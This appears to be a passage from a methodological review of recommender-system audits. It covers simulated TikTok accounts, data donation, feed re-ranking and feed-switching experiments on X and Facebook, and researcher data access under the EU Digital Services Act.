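The team measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests. The 16-year-old beauty account received 148 disclosed and undisclosed advertisements, of which 136 (91.9%) concerned beauty. For the other two minors, 5 of 89 (5.6%) did, so the profiling effect was 86.3 percentage points. It was 83.7 points for the fitness minor and 93.2 for the gaming minor. The law allows TikTok to profile adults for formal advertisements, and there the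 effects were 10.4 to 16.4 points. Comparing minors and adults with the same interests, Solarova and colleagues conclude that profiling of minors through other commercial content was five to eight times stronger than profiling of adults through formal advertisements.

That multiple compares ads that reach users in different ways. TikTok delivers formal ads through its advertising system, whereas disclosed and undisclosed ads are mostly ordinary videos that the recommender selects. An account that likes only beauty videos will receive beauty videos, some of which will be ads. Adults' feeds showed the same pattern, with effects of 60 to 87 points. To tell whether the recommender favours commercial videos as such, an auditor would have to compare these rates with the match rate among non-commercial videos.

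The finding that TikTok complies with the ban on formal advertising is also uncertain, because it rests on only 28 formal advertisements across three minors, one of whom received none. The gaming minor had three matching advertisements out of seven, an effect of 33 points, but seven advertisements are too few to support a conclusion. No two accounts were identical, so the audit cannot show how much results would have differed between two 16-year-olds with the same interest. Two of the minors received little or no formal advertising, but in the beauty pair the minor received more than the adult.

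Under the DSA, content is an advertisement only if the platform is paid specifically to promote it. The ban on profiling minors therefore applies when a shoe company pays TikTok to show a video, but not when it pays an influencer to post the same video, even though the recommender may use the same inferred interests to choose who sees it. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, as a 2006 directive on misleading advertising already does. They would also require platforms to find and correct missing labels, and extend the ban on profiling minors to all commercial content.

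The case for the broader definition is strong because children see the same message whoever received the money, but the extended ban would be harder to apply. TikTok would have to recognise commercial videos reliably, and a classifier as accurate as the researchers' would still mislabel about one in ten. TikTok would also have to decide how to select these videos without profiling, although its feed relies almost entirely on profiling. Another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, already prohibits hidden marketing but does not specifically require platforms to detect it.

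### Polarising topics on TikTok

AI-Auditology's other main TikTok audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the feed pulls users deeper into contested subjects. It ran 68 accounts through US proxies in September 2025 and January 2026. The topics were the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

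The first 32 accounts trained on both cooking and one polarising topic. Soon about 70% of the videos in their feeds matched their interests, but almost all of these were about cooking. A second training session on the polarising topic hardly changed this.

Another 32 accounts, eight for each of the four polarising topics, were trained only on their assigned topic. Over 15 days, the climate accounts together received 6 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. Political videos remained a large and stable part of the politics accounts' feeds, while cooking videos gradually displaced the other three topics. Popularity alone does not explain the difference, since the leading hashtags on vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may treat topics prone to misinformation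 differently.

The script also contributed to this result. These accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video that appeared, so they simulated people who enjoy cooking as much as arguments about vaccines. The audit did not simulate a person who watched only vaccine videos, who might have seen a different feed over the two weeks.

On US politics, accounts mostly received videos from the side they had trained on. Four other accounts, trained on both sides, received far more left-leaning than right-leaning videos. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the opposite skew in 2024. Across 323 week-long runs, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The later result comes from only four accounts and a different moment in US politics, so both findings could accurately describe TikTok when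 each was made.

### Testing TikTok's explanations

Simulated accounts can also expose false explanations for recommendations, because the auditor knows everything each account has done. TikTok, for example, tells users why it recommended particular videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to collect these explanations and compared them with what the accounts had done. One account that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

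In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues attribute the 34% figure to "accounts" that had never commented, but Mousavi and colleagues give it as an example from a single account. The example proves that TikTok gave false explanations, but it is not an estimate of how many were false across the platform. False explanations should still worry a compliance auditor because, as *Beyond the Checkbox* argues, checking a recommender against the platform's own explanations is circular if nobody has checked the explanations.

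### Whether the results can be repeated

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier TikTok audits, one by Boeker and Urman from 2022 and another by Vombatkere and colleagues from 2024. Both had measured how strongly watching, liking and following shape the feed. The replication took about nine person-months, with data collected in January and February 2025. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's link led to nothing usable. TikTok had also changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, and the old scripts could handle neither.

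The main result also differed from that of the earlier audits, which found that following a creator had the strongest effect. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did, especially when an account played a video four times. TikTok may have changed its recommender between the audits, but the earlier scripts had also sometimes played the videos of interest for less time than the others, which would have hidden the effect of watching.

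A third possible explanation is that likes seemed weak because they never reached the recommender. The team used EU data-protection law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The two AI-Auditology audits described above also used the website, so their accounts may have signalled their interests mainly through watch time. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, point out that most TikTok audits rely on the website, although it lacks some of the app's features and has few users.

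The choice of similarity measure could also change the apparent effect of location. By Jaccard similarity, feeds in different countries had roughly a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag: similarity was then about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

TikTok also banned 5 accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up. If platforms ban some kinds of account sooner than others, the remaining accounts no longer allow a fair comparison, so auditors should report how many accounts they lost from each group.

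Sock-puppet results can be repeatable. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests within a short period, they reached the same conclusions. A sock-puppet audit is reliable evidence about the version of the platform and the interface it tested, on the date of the test. To check whether a company has fixed a problem, a regulator needs the same test before and after the change, with published code and saved videos. The test also has to run long enough to show whether an effect lasts. Kaplan and colleagues found that marking videos "Not Interested" reduced an unwanted topic, but that the topic came to dominate many of the accounts' feeds again once they stopped signalling disinterest.

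### More lifelike accounts

Simple scripts imitate users poorly. They watch every matching video to the end, whereas real TikTok users leave most videos early, according to research that Mosnar and colleagues cite.

In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used *counterfactual bots* to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. Several bots first replayed the same real person's viewing history, which gave YouTube the same information about each. One bot then watched the videos the person had watched next, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always accepting the next recommendation. The difference between them showed what the person's own choices added. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the gap was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. This was evidence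 against the theory that YouTube's algorithm was driving people to extremes, at least in the years after the company changed it in 2019. To use this method, an auditor must obtain real viewing histories.

Auditors can now use language models to simulate people without copying real ones. Morosini and colleagues based the 14 personas in their audit of X on US census data and a published typology of political views, and assigned each persona to 80 accounts. For every post, the model reasoned as the account's persona and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. KInIT's method uses a language model only to label each video, and a fixed rule then determines what the account does.

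The personas help to separate who users are from what they do. People of 25 and 55 receive different feeds partly because they click on different things. Morosini and colleagues keep the persona's behaviour π the same and change only the age, gender or location that the platform can detect. If *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, the effect of changing a signal from s₀ to s₁ is:

Δ = (average *Y* with signal s₁ and behaviour π) − (average *Y* with signal s₀ and behaviour π)

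They argue that any bias in how the model plays a persona cancels out, because it affects both averages. This holds for a comparison within one persona, provided the platform's response to age does not depend on the distorted behaviour. It does not hold for a claim about what left-leaning users see, which depends on whether the agents like what left-leaning people would like. Running the same personas on a second language model would be an easy way to check this.

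### What a simulated account cannot show

Simulated accounts cannot show how many real users are affected, however many accounts an audit uses. The beauty account's feed was 26% advertising, but the researchers invented its user and gave her a single interest, so the audit cannot establish how many German 16-year-olds have similar feeds. Six accounts in one country also cannot support Solarova and colleagues' view that their findings generalise to other topics and locations. The accounts do prove that a feed with that much advertising is possible, and one clear case may be enough for some legal questions.

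Simulated accounts also cannot show how a feed affects its users. In the YouTube experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers gave real participants either slanted or balanced recommendations and found only limited effects on their political attitudes, though months of exposure might have larger effects.

Tests with simulated accounts can also detect a skew without revealing its cause. According to Snurb's *Assessing the Supply of and Demand for Political Videos on TikTok* (2026), Felix Gaisbauer objected at a conference in September 2026 that simulated accounts may receive more right-leaning videos simply because the platform has more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible figures such as likes, plays and follower counts. The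 observed skew was substantially larger than these models predicted, but the team still could not determine whether it came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

### Terms of service and ethics

Running automated accounts can breach a platform's terms of service. In the United States, the ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers, concerned criminal liability for such breaches under a computer-crime law. A platform can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Morosini and colleagues rely on the case and read it more broadly, as allowing researchers to violate terms of service.

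The AI-Auditology researchers argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits the breach when the research concerns systemic risks. But that article requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data. It does not mention fake accounts, and a feed personalised for one account is not obviously public. The argument is weaker still for the audit of polarising topics, because that audit studied feeds in the United States and the article covers research into risks in the EU. An auditor should take legal advice first, as both teams did.

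Simulated accounts also affect other people. Every like helps a video, even one that spreads vaccine misinformation, and an advertiser may pay to reach a bot. Auditors can limit these effects by running no more accounts than they need for the statistical analysis. The agents on X never posted anything, and Mosnar and colleagues undid their accounts' likes and follows afterwards where they could. In workshops with lawyers and ethicists before its audits, KInIT's team identified 36 ethical risks. One was the strain of viewing harmful videos, so the researchers did all the manual labelling themselves.

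To keep its accounts running, KInIT wrote browser software that leaves fewer signs of automation, and pays an outside service to solve TikTok's CAPTCHAs. Organisers of covert influence campaigns use similar techniques, so TikTok has good reason to block them. Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate audits from bans. But a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could show those accounts a cleaner feed, so any exemption would have to hide the accounts' identities from the people who run the recommender.

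## Studying the feeds of real users

An auditor who wants to know how many German 16-year-olds have feeds full of undisclosed advertising has to study real German 16-year-olds. These teenagers can give the auditor a copy of their platform data or let software record what appears on their screens. To find out how a feed affects people, the auditor has to change it for some users and compare them with users whose feeds stay the same.

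### Collecting donated data

Data donation relies on a legal right. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and platforms respond with an export file. A donation usually takes six steps:

1. The auditor recruits users, often through a survey panel, and asks about anything the file will not contain, such as their political views.
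2. Each participant requests the file, chooses the period it should cover and waits for the platform to deliver it.
3. The participant opens the file in a donation tool, which runs on their own computer and extracts only the records the study needs. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, describe several such tools, including Port and the Data Donation Module.
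4. The participant reviews the extract, deletes anything they want to keep private and sends the rest.
5. The auditor uses a code to link the donation to the survey answers.
6. The auditor looks up the content. An entry in TikTok's watch history is only a time and a link, so the auditor must retrieve each video, and some will have disappeared.

Audits that use donated data are limited by what platforms include in their export files. According to *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, TikTok's file typically covers three months of viewing and Instagram's only seven days, while YouTube lets users choose. In a randomised test with Facebook and Instagram users, *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that people who were asked for their whole account history dropped out more often than those asked for one year, mainly because the platforms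 took longer to deliver the larger files. Platforms also change their files without warning. Facebook did so during the four-platform study, and the researchers' script lost an unknown number of donations.

A watch history leaves out what the system offered further down the page, and a bare link does not show whether the user found the video through the feed, a search or a friend.

A browser extension can record the feed itself. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues wrote one for their experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). It saved the first 100 posts of each participant's algorithmic feed and the first 100 of their chronological feed, which gave every user a personal baseline. But an extension works only in a desktop browser, and most people use apps. Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender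 systems* (2022), also warned that only people enthusiastic about auditing will install one. Screen capture, in which users take screenshots or software takes them at intervals, works in apps but also records whatever else is on the screen, including private messages.

### Who donates, and who drops out

Far more people agree to donate their data than actually donate it. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked German Facebook users for two export files and reviewed earlier attempts by others. The table also includes the first round of the four-platform study.

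| Request | People asked | Agreed | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook files, Germany, 2021 | 913 | 725 (79%) | 345 (38%) |
| Screenshots of phone screen time, Netherlands | 404 | 307 (76%) | about 46 (11%) |
| Instagram files, Dutch adolescents | 388 | 148 (38%) | 102 (26%) |
| Files from any of four platforms, Germany, 2024 | 2,318 | not reported | 297 (13%) |

According to the summary of the Facebook study, about one-third of those willing to donate their data succeeded. Zhao and colleagues repeat this figure, but the study's own counts give 48% (345 of 725). The rate would probably be lower among the general public, because everyone in the panel had already installed tracking software on at least one device. Of the 41 people who explained why they had not donated, 83% mentioned technical problems.

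A low donation rate biases the result only if donors' feeds differ from other people's:

bias = (1 − r) × (donors' average − non-donors' average)

Here *r* is the share of people who donate. Suppose 13% donate, and political videos make up 20% of their feeds but 12% of everyone else's. The true average across both groups is about 13%, so the donated data overstate it by 7 percentage points (0.87 × 8). If 38% donated and the difference between the groups stayed the same, the error would still be 5 points.

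The auditor cannot see the non-donors' feeds but can compare their survey answers with the donors'. Keusch and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups used Facebook, although donors trusted researchers more. This finding eases concern that donors use the platform more or less than non-donors do, but the content of their feeds could still differ.

Dropout is worse when an audit has to be repeated, for instance to check whether a platform has fixed a problem. In the four-platform study, 68% of the first-round donors donated no data in the second round six months later. Donating was optional and paid only €3 to €5 per file, so a better-funded audit might keep more donors.

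### Protecting donors and their contacts

Letting participants inspect their data before they send it has been part of the method for years, and appears in the checklist in *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020). In the four-platform study, 13% of first-round donors deleted something, and those who did often removed most of the records concerned, which could leave large gaps in the data. But they mainly removed searches, comments and usernames, and nobody deleted any of their TikTok watch history, so the right to delete seems to do little harm to an audit of recommendations.

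Export files can also contain messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Zhao and colleagues describe a tool called Dona that keeps the times and lengths of messages and discards the text before anything leaves the participant's browser. They argue that this is too strict for some research, because a message's length doesn't show whether it is supportive or hostile. Feed auditors rarely face this trade-off, because recommended posts are mostly public and private messages can stay on the participant's computer.

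### Re-ranking X without its help

A browser extension can rearrange a feed as well as record it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) rearranged feeds this way during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether hostile political posts cause *affective polarisation*, meaning dislike of the other party.

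The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes the method. When a participant opened X's For You feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The server then reordered the posts, which delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened.

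The 1,256 people who finished the study each took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that fitted the participant's own politics. The team took these posts from other participants' feeds because it had no access to X's full stock of posts. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, then the intervention ran for seven. Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 in a final survey and in short questions within the feed.

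| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, final survey (95% interval) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The two experiments had opposite effects, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. But both intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so the effect could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of a two-degree shift to about three years of growth in partisan animosity in the United States. The final survey took place a day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

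The experiment shows that hostile posts polarise people, whatever puts them in the feed, but it doesn't establish that X's algorithm does. Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies such posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. In their data, however, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones.

The two versions of the study give different impressions of how a calmer feed affects engagement. The preprint reported no significant change. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. If a regulator asks a platform to make this change, the company will probably object that users would spend less time on it and like fewer posts.

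The participants were partisan Americans who used X in a desktop browser. The team excluded about a quarter of those it screened because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds. The result may not hold for phone users, for people who see little politics, or outside an election campaign.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues needed no software to test X's own algorithm, because in the summer of 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological one. The team recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, which is the default. Because participants had started on different feeds, the team could study the effect of switching the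 algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

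All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Opinions seemed to shift among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The comparison with no significant effect had more participants (3,759 against 1,206), so a small sample does not explain the asymmetry. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political opinions. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, calculated from the published p-value. That interval excludes a reversal as large as the original effect.

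Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Those follows remain when the algorithm is switched off, so the activists keep appearing in the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

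The explanation is plausible but not certain. Users were not randomly assigned to their original feeds, and those who had chosen the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for such differences, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still account for it. Many of those who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the default one before, so the experiment did not capture their first encounter with the algorithm.

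If the explanation is right, the chronological feed, the most common baseline in feed audits, is less reliable. When the algorithm suggested some of the accounts a person follows, their chronological feed already reflects part of the algorithm's influence, so the amplification ratio will be too low.

### The Meta election studies

The best-known earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. It was one of a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram that Meta and outside academics worked on together for the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, as they report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs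 (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It contained more political material, more material from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. It did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex's summary, this cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%, and it left people knowing less about the news but did not significantly change their polarisation.

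These results seem to conflict with the re-ranking experiment on X. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert consulted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), thinks they can be reconciled because the X experiment targeted hostility, while the earlier ones adjusted political exposure more broadly. A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and on Facebook, less incivility and more untrustworthy content may have had opposite effects on people's feelings.

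The dispute over the study concerns its control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Some of these changes made untrustworthy news less visible. The control group stayed on the algorithmic feed, so it may have seen less untrustworthy news than usual.

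Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency measures caused that whole drop, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the measures explain only part of the gap between the feeds.

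The control feed also changed during the study. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which describes 12 of the 63 measures. One measure demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta ended it on 30 November 2020, more than three weeks before the experiment finished, and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol in January.

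Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their article had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is correct but does not fully answer the criticism, because readers could not have known that the ranking system had changed partway through the study.

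According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. The project's independent ombudsman called this arrangement "independence by permission". Outsiders could not tell exactly what the control group had received, so an auditor in the same position should insist on a dated log of every ranking change that affects either group, and should save samples of both feeds throughout.

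Working without the platform does not remove this problem. Gauthier and colleagues accept that X could have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowledge. They also had to rely mainly on participants' reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was about a ninth the size of Meta's. Results from all such studies also become outdated. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found later changes to the feed, so the 2020 experiment tested an algorithm that Facebook no longer uses.

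### Effects on networks and small groups

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of individual users on a platform that otherwise kept its ordinary algorithm. The politicians, newspapers and friends they followed were still posting under that algorithm. If it rewards anger, a newspaper may write angrier headlines, and people in both the treatment and the control group will read them. Comparing the groups cannot reveal this effect because it is the same in both.

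A simple model makes the gap clear. Let *b* be the effect of changing a person's own feed, *c* the effect on that person of changing everybody else's, and *s* the share of all users whose feeds change:

total effect = b + c × s

In a trial, *s* is close to zero, so the auditor measures *b* alone. If the platform changes the feed for everyone, *s* is 1 and the effect is *b* + *c*. Suppose a new ranking warms people's feelings by 1 degree directly and by another 4 because publishers and friends become less hostile. The trial will measure only the 1 degree, although the full effect is 5. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, the trial will overstate the benefit. A trial that finds no effect is evidence that *b* is small, but it doesn't measure *c*.

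Measuring *c* requires changing the feed for whole communities, such as all users in some regions, and comparing them with communities where it stays the same. In practice, only the platform can do this. Even then, people follow accounts in other regions, which makes the comparison less reliable, and there are few regions to compare.

An average can hide a large effect on a small group. If 2% of users become 20 degrees colder and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.4 degrees. The experiments of Piccardi and colleagues were large enough to detect average shifts of about 2 degrees or more. In the larger one, 2% of participants would have been about 15 people, with seven or eight in each condition, too few to analyse separately. On a platform with 45 million users, 2% is 900,000 people. The average change can also be zero because opposite changes cancel out.

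To find such effects, an auditor has to decide beforehand who might be vulnerable, recruit enough of them and name the comparison in the published plan. Adding diet videos to the feeds of teenagers with eating disorders would be unethical, so the auditor can only remove them. The X experiment suggests that removing an influence may not undo its earlier effects. If these teenagers feel no better after a month without diet videos, the feed may still have harmed them earlier.

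### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the platform respond to one signal, such as a stated age? | Simulated accounts | Unrealistic behaviour |
| How much of this content do real users see? | Donated data | Donors who differ from other users |
| Does the algorithm add this content to real users' feeds? | A browser extension that records both the audited feed and a baseline | Missing app users, and followed accounts that the algorithm suggested |
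| Does this content change how people think or feel? | A re-ranking experiment | Short duration, and averages that hide small groups |
| Does the platform's own algorithm change people? | Random assignment to feed settings, in both directions | Unannounced changes to the algorithm |
| Does the algorithm change what publishers and politicians post? | Changes to whole regions, with the platform's help | Few regions, and contact between them |

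Many complaints involve several of these questions. One example is the concern that a video app steers 15-year-olds who watch fitness videos towards videos about extreme diets. Simulated accounts are the sensible place to start, because they can show whether lingering on fitness videos changes the feed, and no child has to see the result. If the feed does change, donated watch histories can show how many teenagers see the diet videos, provided the auditor plans for obtaining parental consent and for perhaps three-quarters of those invited not donating. An experiment that removes the diet videos is worth running only if the dispute is about whether they do harm. If the law already requires the company to keep them away from children, evidence that children see them may be enough.

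## Getting inside access: platform data and source code

Donated watch histories can show how many teenagers see videos about extreme diets, but not why the app chose those videos or what the company knew about the problem. The company holds that evidence, and auditors can get some of it through a research API, which lets a program search the platform's records. If the company cooperates or is legally compelled, auditors may also see internal logs, source code or the models.

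| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Feeds, search results or chatbot answers | How the system treats the accounts tested | Why, and how many people it affects |
| Research interface | Searchable records of public posts | How much public material of one kind exists, and how much engagement it gets | What the system showed to each user |
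| Internal logs and experiment results | Records of who saw what, and of the company's own trials | How many people saw the material, and what happened when the company changed the system | The mechanism, unless a trial isolated it |
| Source code | The rules for gathering, filtering and scoring items | Which mechanisms exist and what information they use | How strongly they act, if the settings are missing |
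| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training | How a score changes when one fact about a post changes | What happened in practice, without the real inputs |

Model weights are different from the ranking weights that a platform chooses for its feed's scoring formula. Each row gives deeper access to the system, but deeper access is not always more useful. To count the affected teenagers, for example, an auditor needs logs, and neither code nor model weights would help.

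### Why outputs may not be enough

An audit that uses only inputs and outputs treats the system as a "black box". Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying on such audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In Bekavac and Mayer's summary of the argument, an auditor should also be able to look inside the system ("white-box" access) and see related material, such as its documentation and records of how the company deploys it ("outside-the-box" access).

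The main argument for inside access to a recommender is that simulated accounts cannot tell apart the possible causes of what it shows. Lingering on fitness videos might lead to diet videos because the system treats the two topics as one interest, ranks videos higher when people replay them, or draws on a list of promoted videos that staff maintain. Each cause needs a different remedy. Outside tests also cover only what the auditor thought to test. In X's code, Bekavac and Mayer found a category of "evergreen" posts that the system can fetch through extra routes, which an outsider would have had no reason to test for.

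The cause can also matter in court. The US law known as Section 230 and the DSA both limit platforms' liability for what users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that these protections do not extend to a platform's own design decisions, so evidence about the mechanism could help establish responsibility. This is unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

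Platforms object that their ranking logic and settings are trade secrets, and that disclosing them would weaken security, because spammers who knew a filter's exact threshold could write posts that stay just below it. The security concern is a good reason not to publish thresholds, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor bound by confidentiality. An auditor also does not always need to possess the model. The company could run it on pairs of posts that differ in one respect and return the scores, although the auditor would then have to trust that the company had used the right model.

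### The three routes in Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and researchers different rights to data from the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission had designated about 25 of these services by September 2026. They now include ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

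**Regulators** have the broadest access. Article 40(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them demand the data they need to check compliance. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) describes this provision as part of a toolbox for opening the "black box". Under Article 40(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, regulators can also require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Both powers belong to the European Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. The auditors whom platforms appoint for their yearly audits have separate rights.

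**Vetted researchers** can obtain non-public data under Article 40(4) to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them. They apply to a coordinator, not to the platform.

**Other researchers** can request publicly accessible data directly from the platform under Article 40(12). According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*, the Commission said in its decision fining X that a platform cannot refuse researchers solely because they lack a university affiliation. A platform also cannot ban scraping by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. That helps auditors who collect public posts themselves, but it doesn't settle whether they may run fake accounts. Platforms apply the article very differently. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok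 approved about three-quarters.

Whether vetted researchers can demand source code is uncertain. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), the DSA never defines "data", and platforms take advantage of this by narrowing the word to aggregated, predefined datasets. Bekavac and Mayer note that Article 40(4) doesn't exclude code, but that the DSA doesn't name it either. Until a regulator or court decides, an auditor has a better chance of getting experiment results and records of changes, which the implementing rules list as examples of data.

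### What the research interfaces leave out

Meta and TikTok meet their public-data duty mainly through research interfaces. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how complete these interfaces are in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*. They ran one simulated account on TikTok and one on Instagram during election campaigns, saved everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers (more than 4,000 posts), and compared it with what the interfaces offered for the same posts.

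| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Feed recorded | For You, July to November 2024 | Explore, January to February 2025 |
| Posts available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available per post | 17% (32 of 186) | 42% (100 of 236) |
| Limit on queries | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |
| Limit on records | 100,000 a day | 500,000 a week, with a separate limit of 500,000 comments |

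The Instagram figure of 50% is out of date. It reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would exclude 49.35% of the recorded posts. A threshold of 1,000 followers would exclude 11.45%, and the threshold of 100 that Meta adopted in November 2025 excludes 2.47%. By the paper's dates, Meta introduced the 1,000-follower threshold two months before recording began on the Instagram account, so the 50% figure may have overstated the loss even then. However, Meta set a separate, higher threshold for downloading data.

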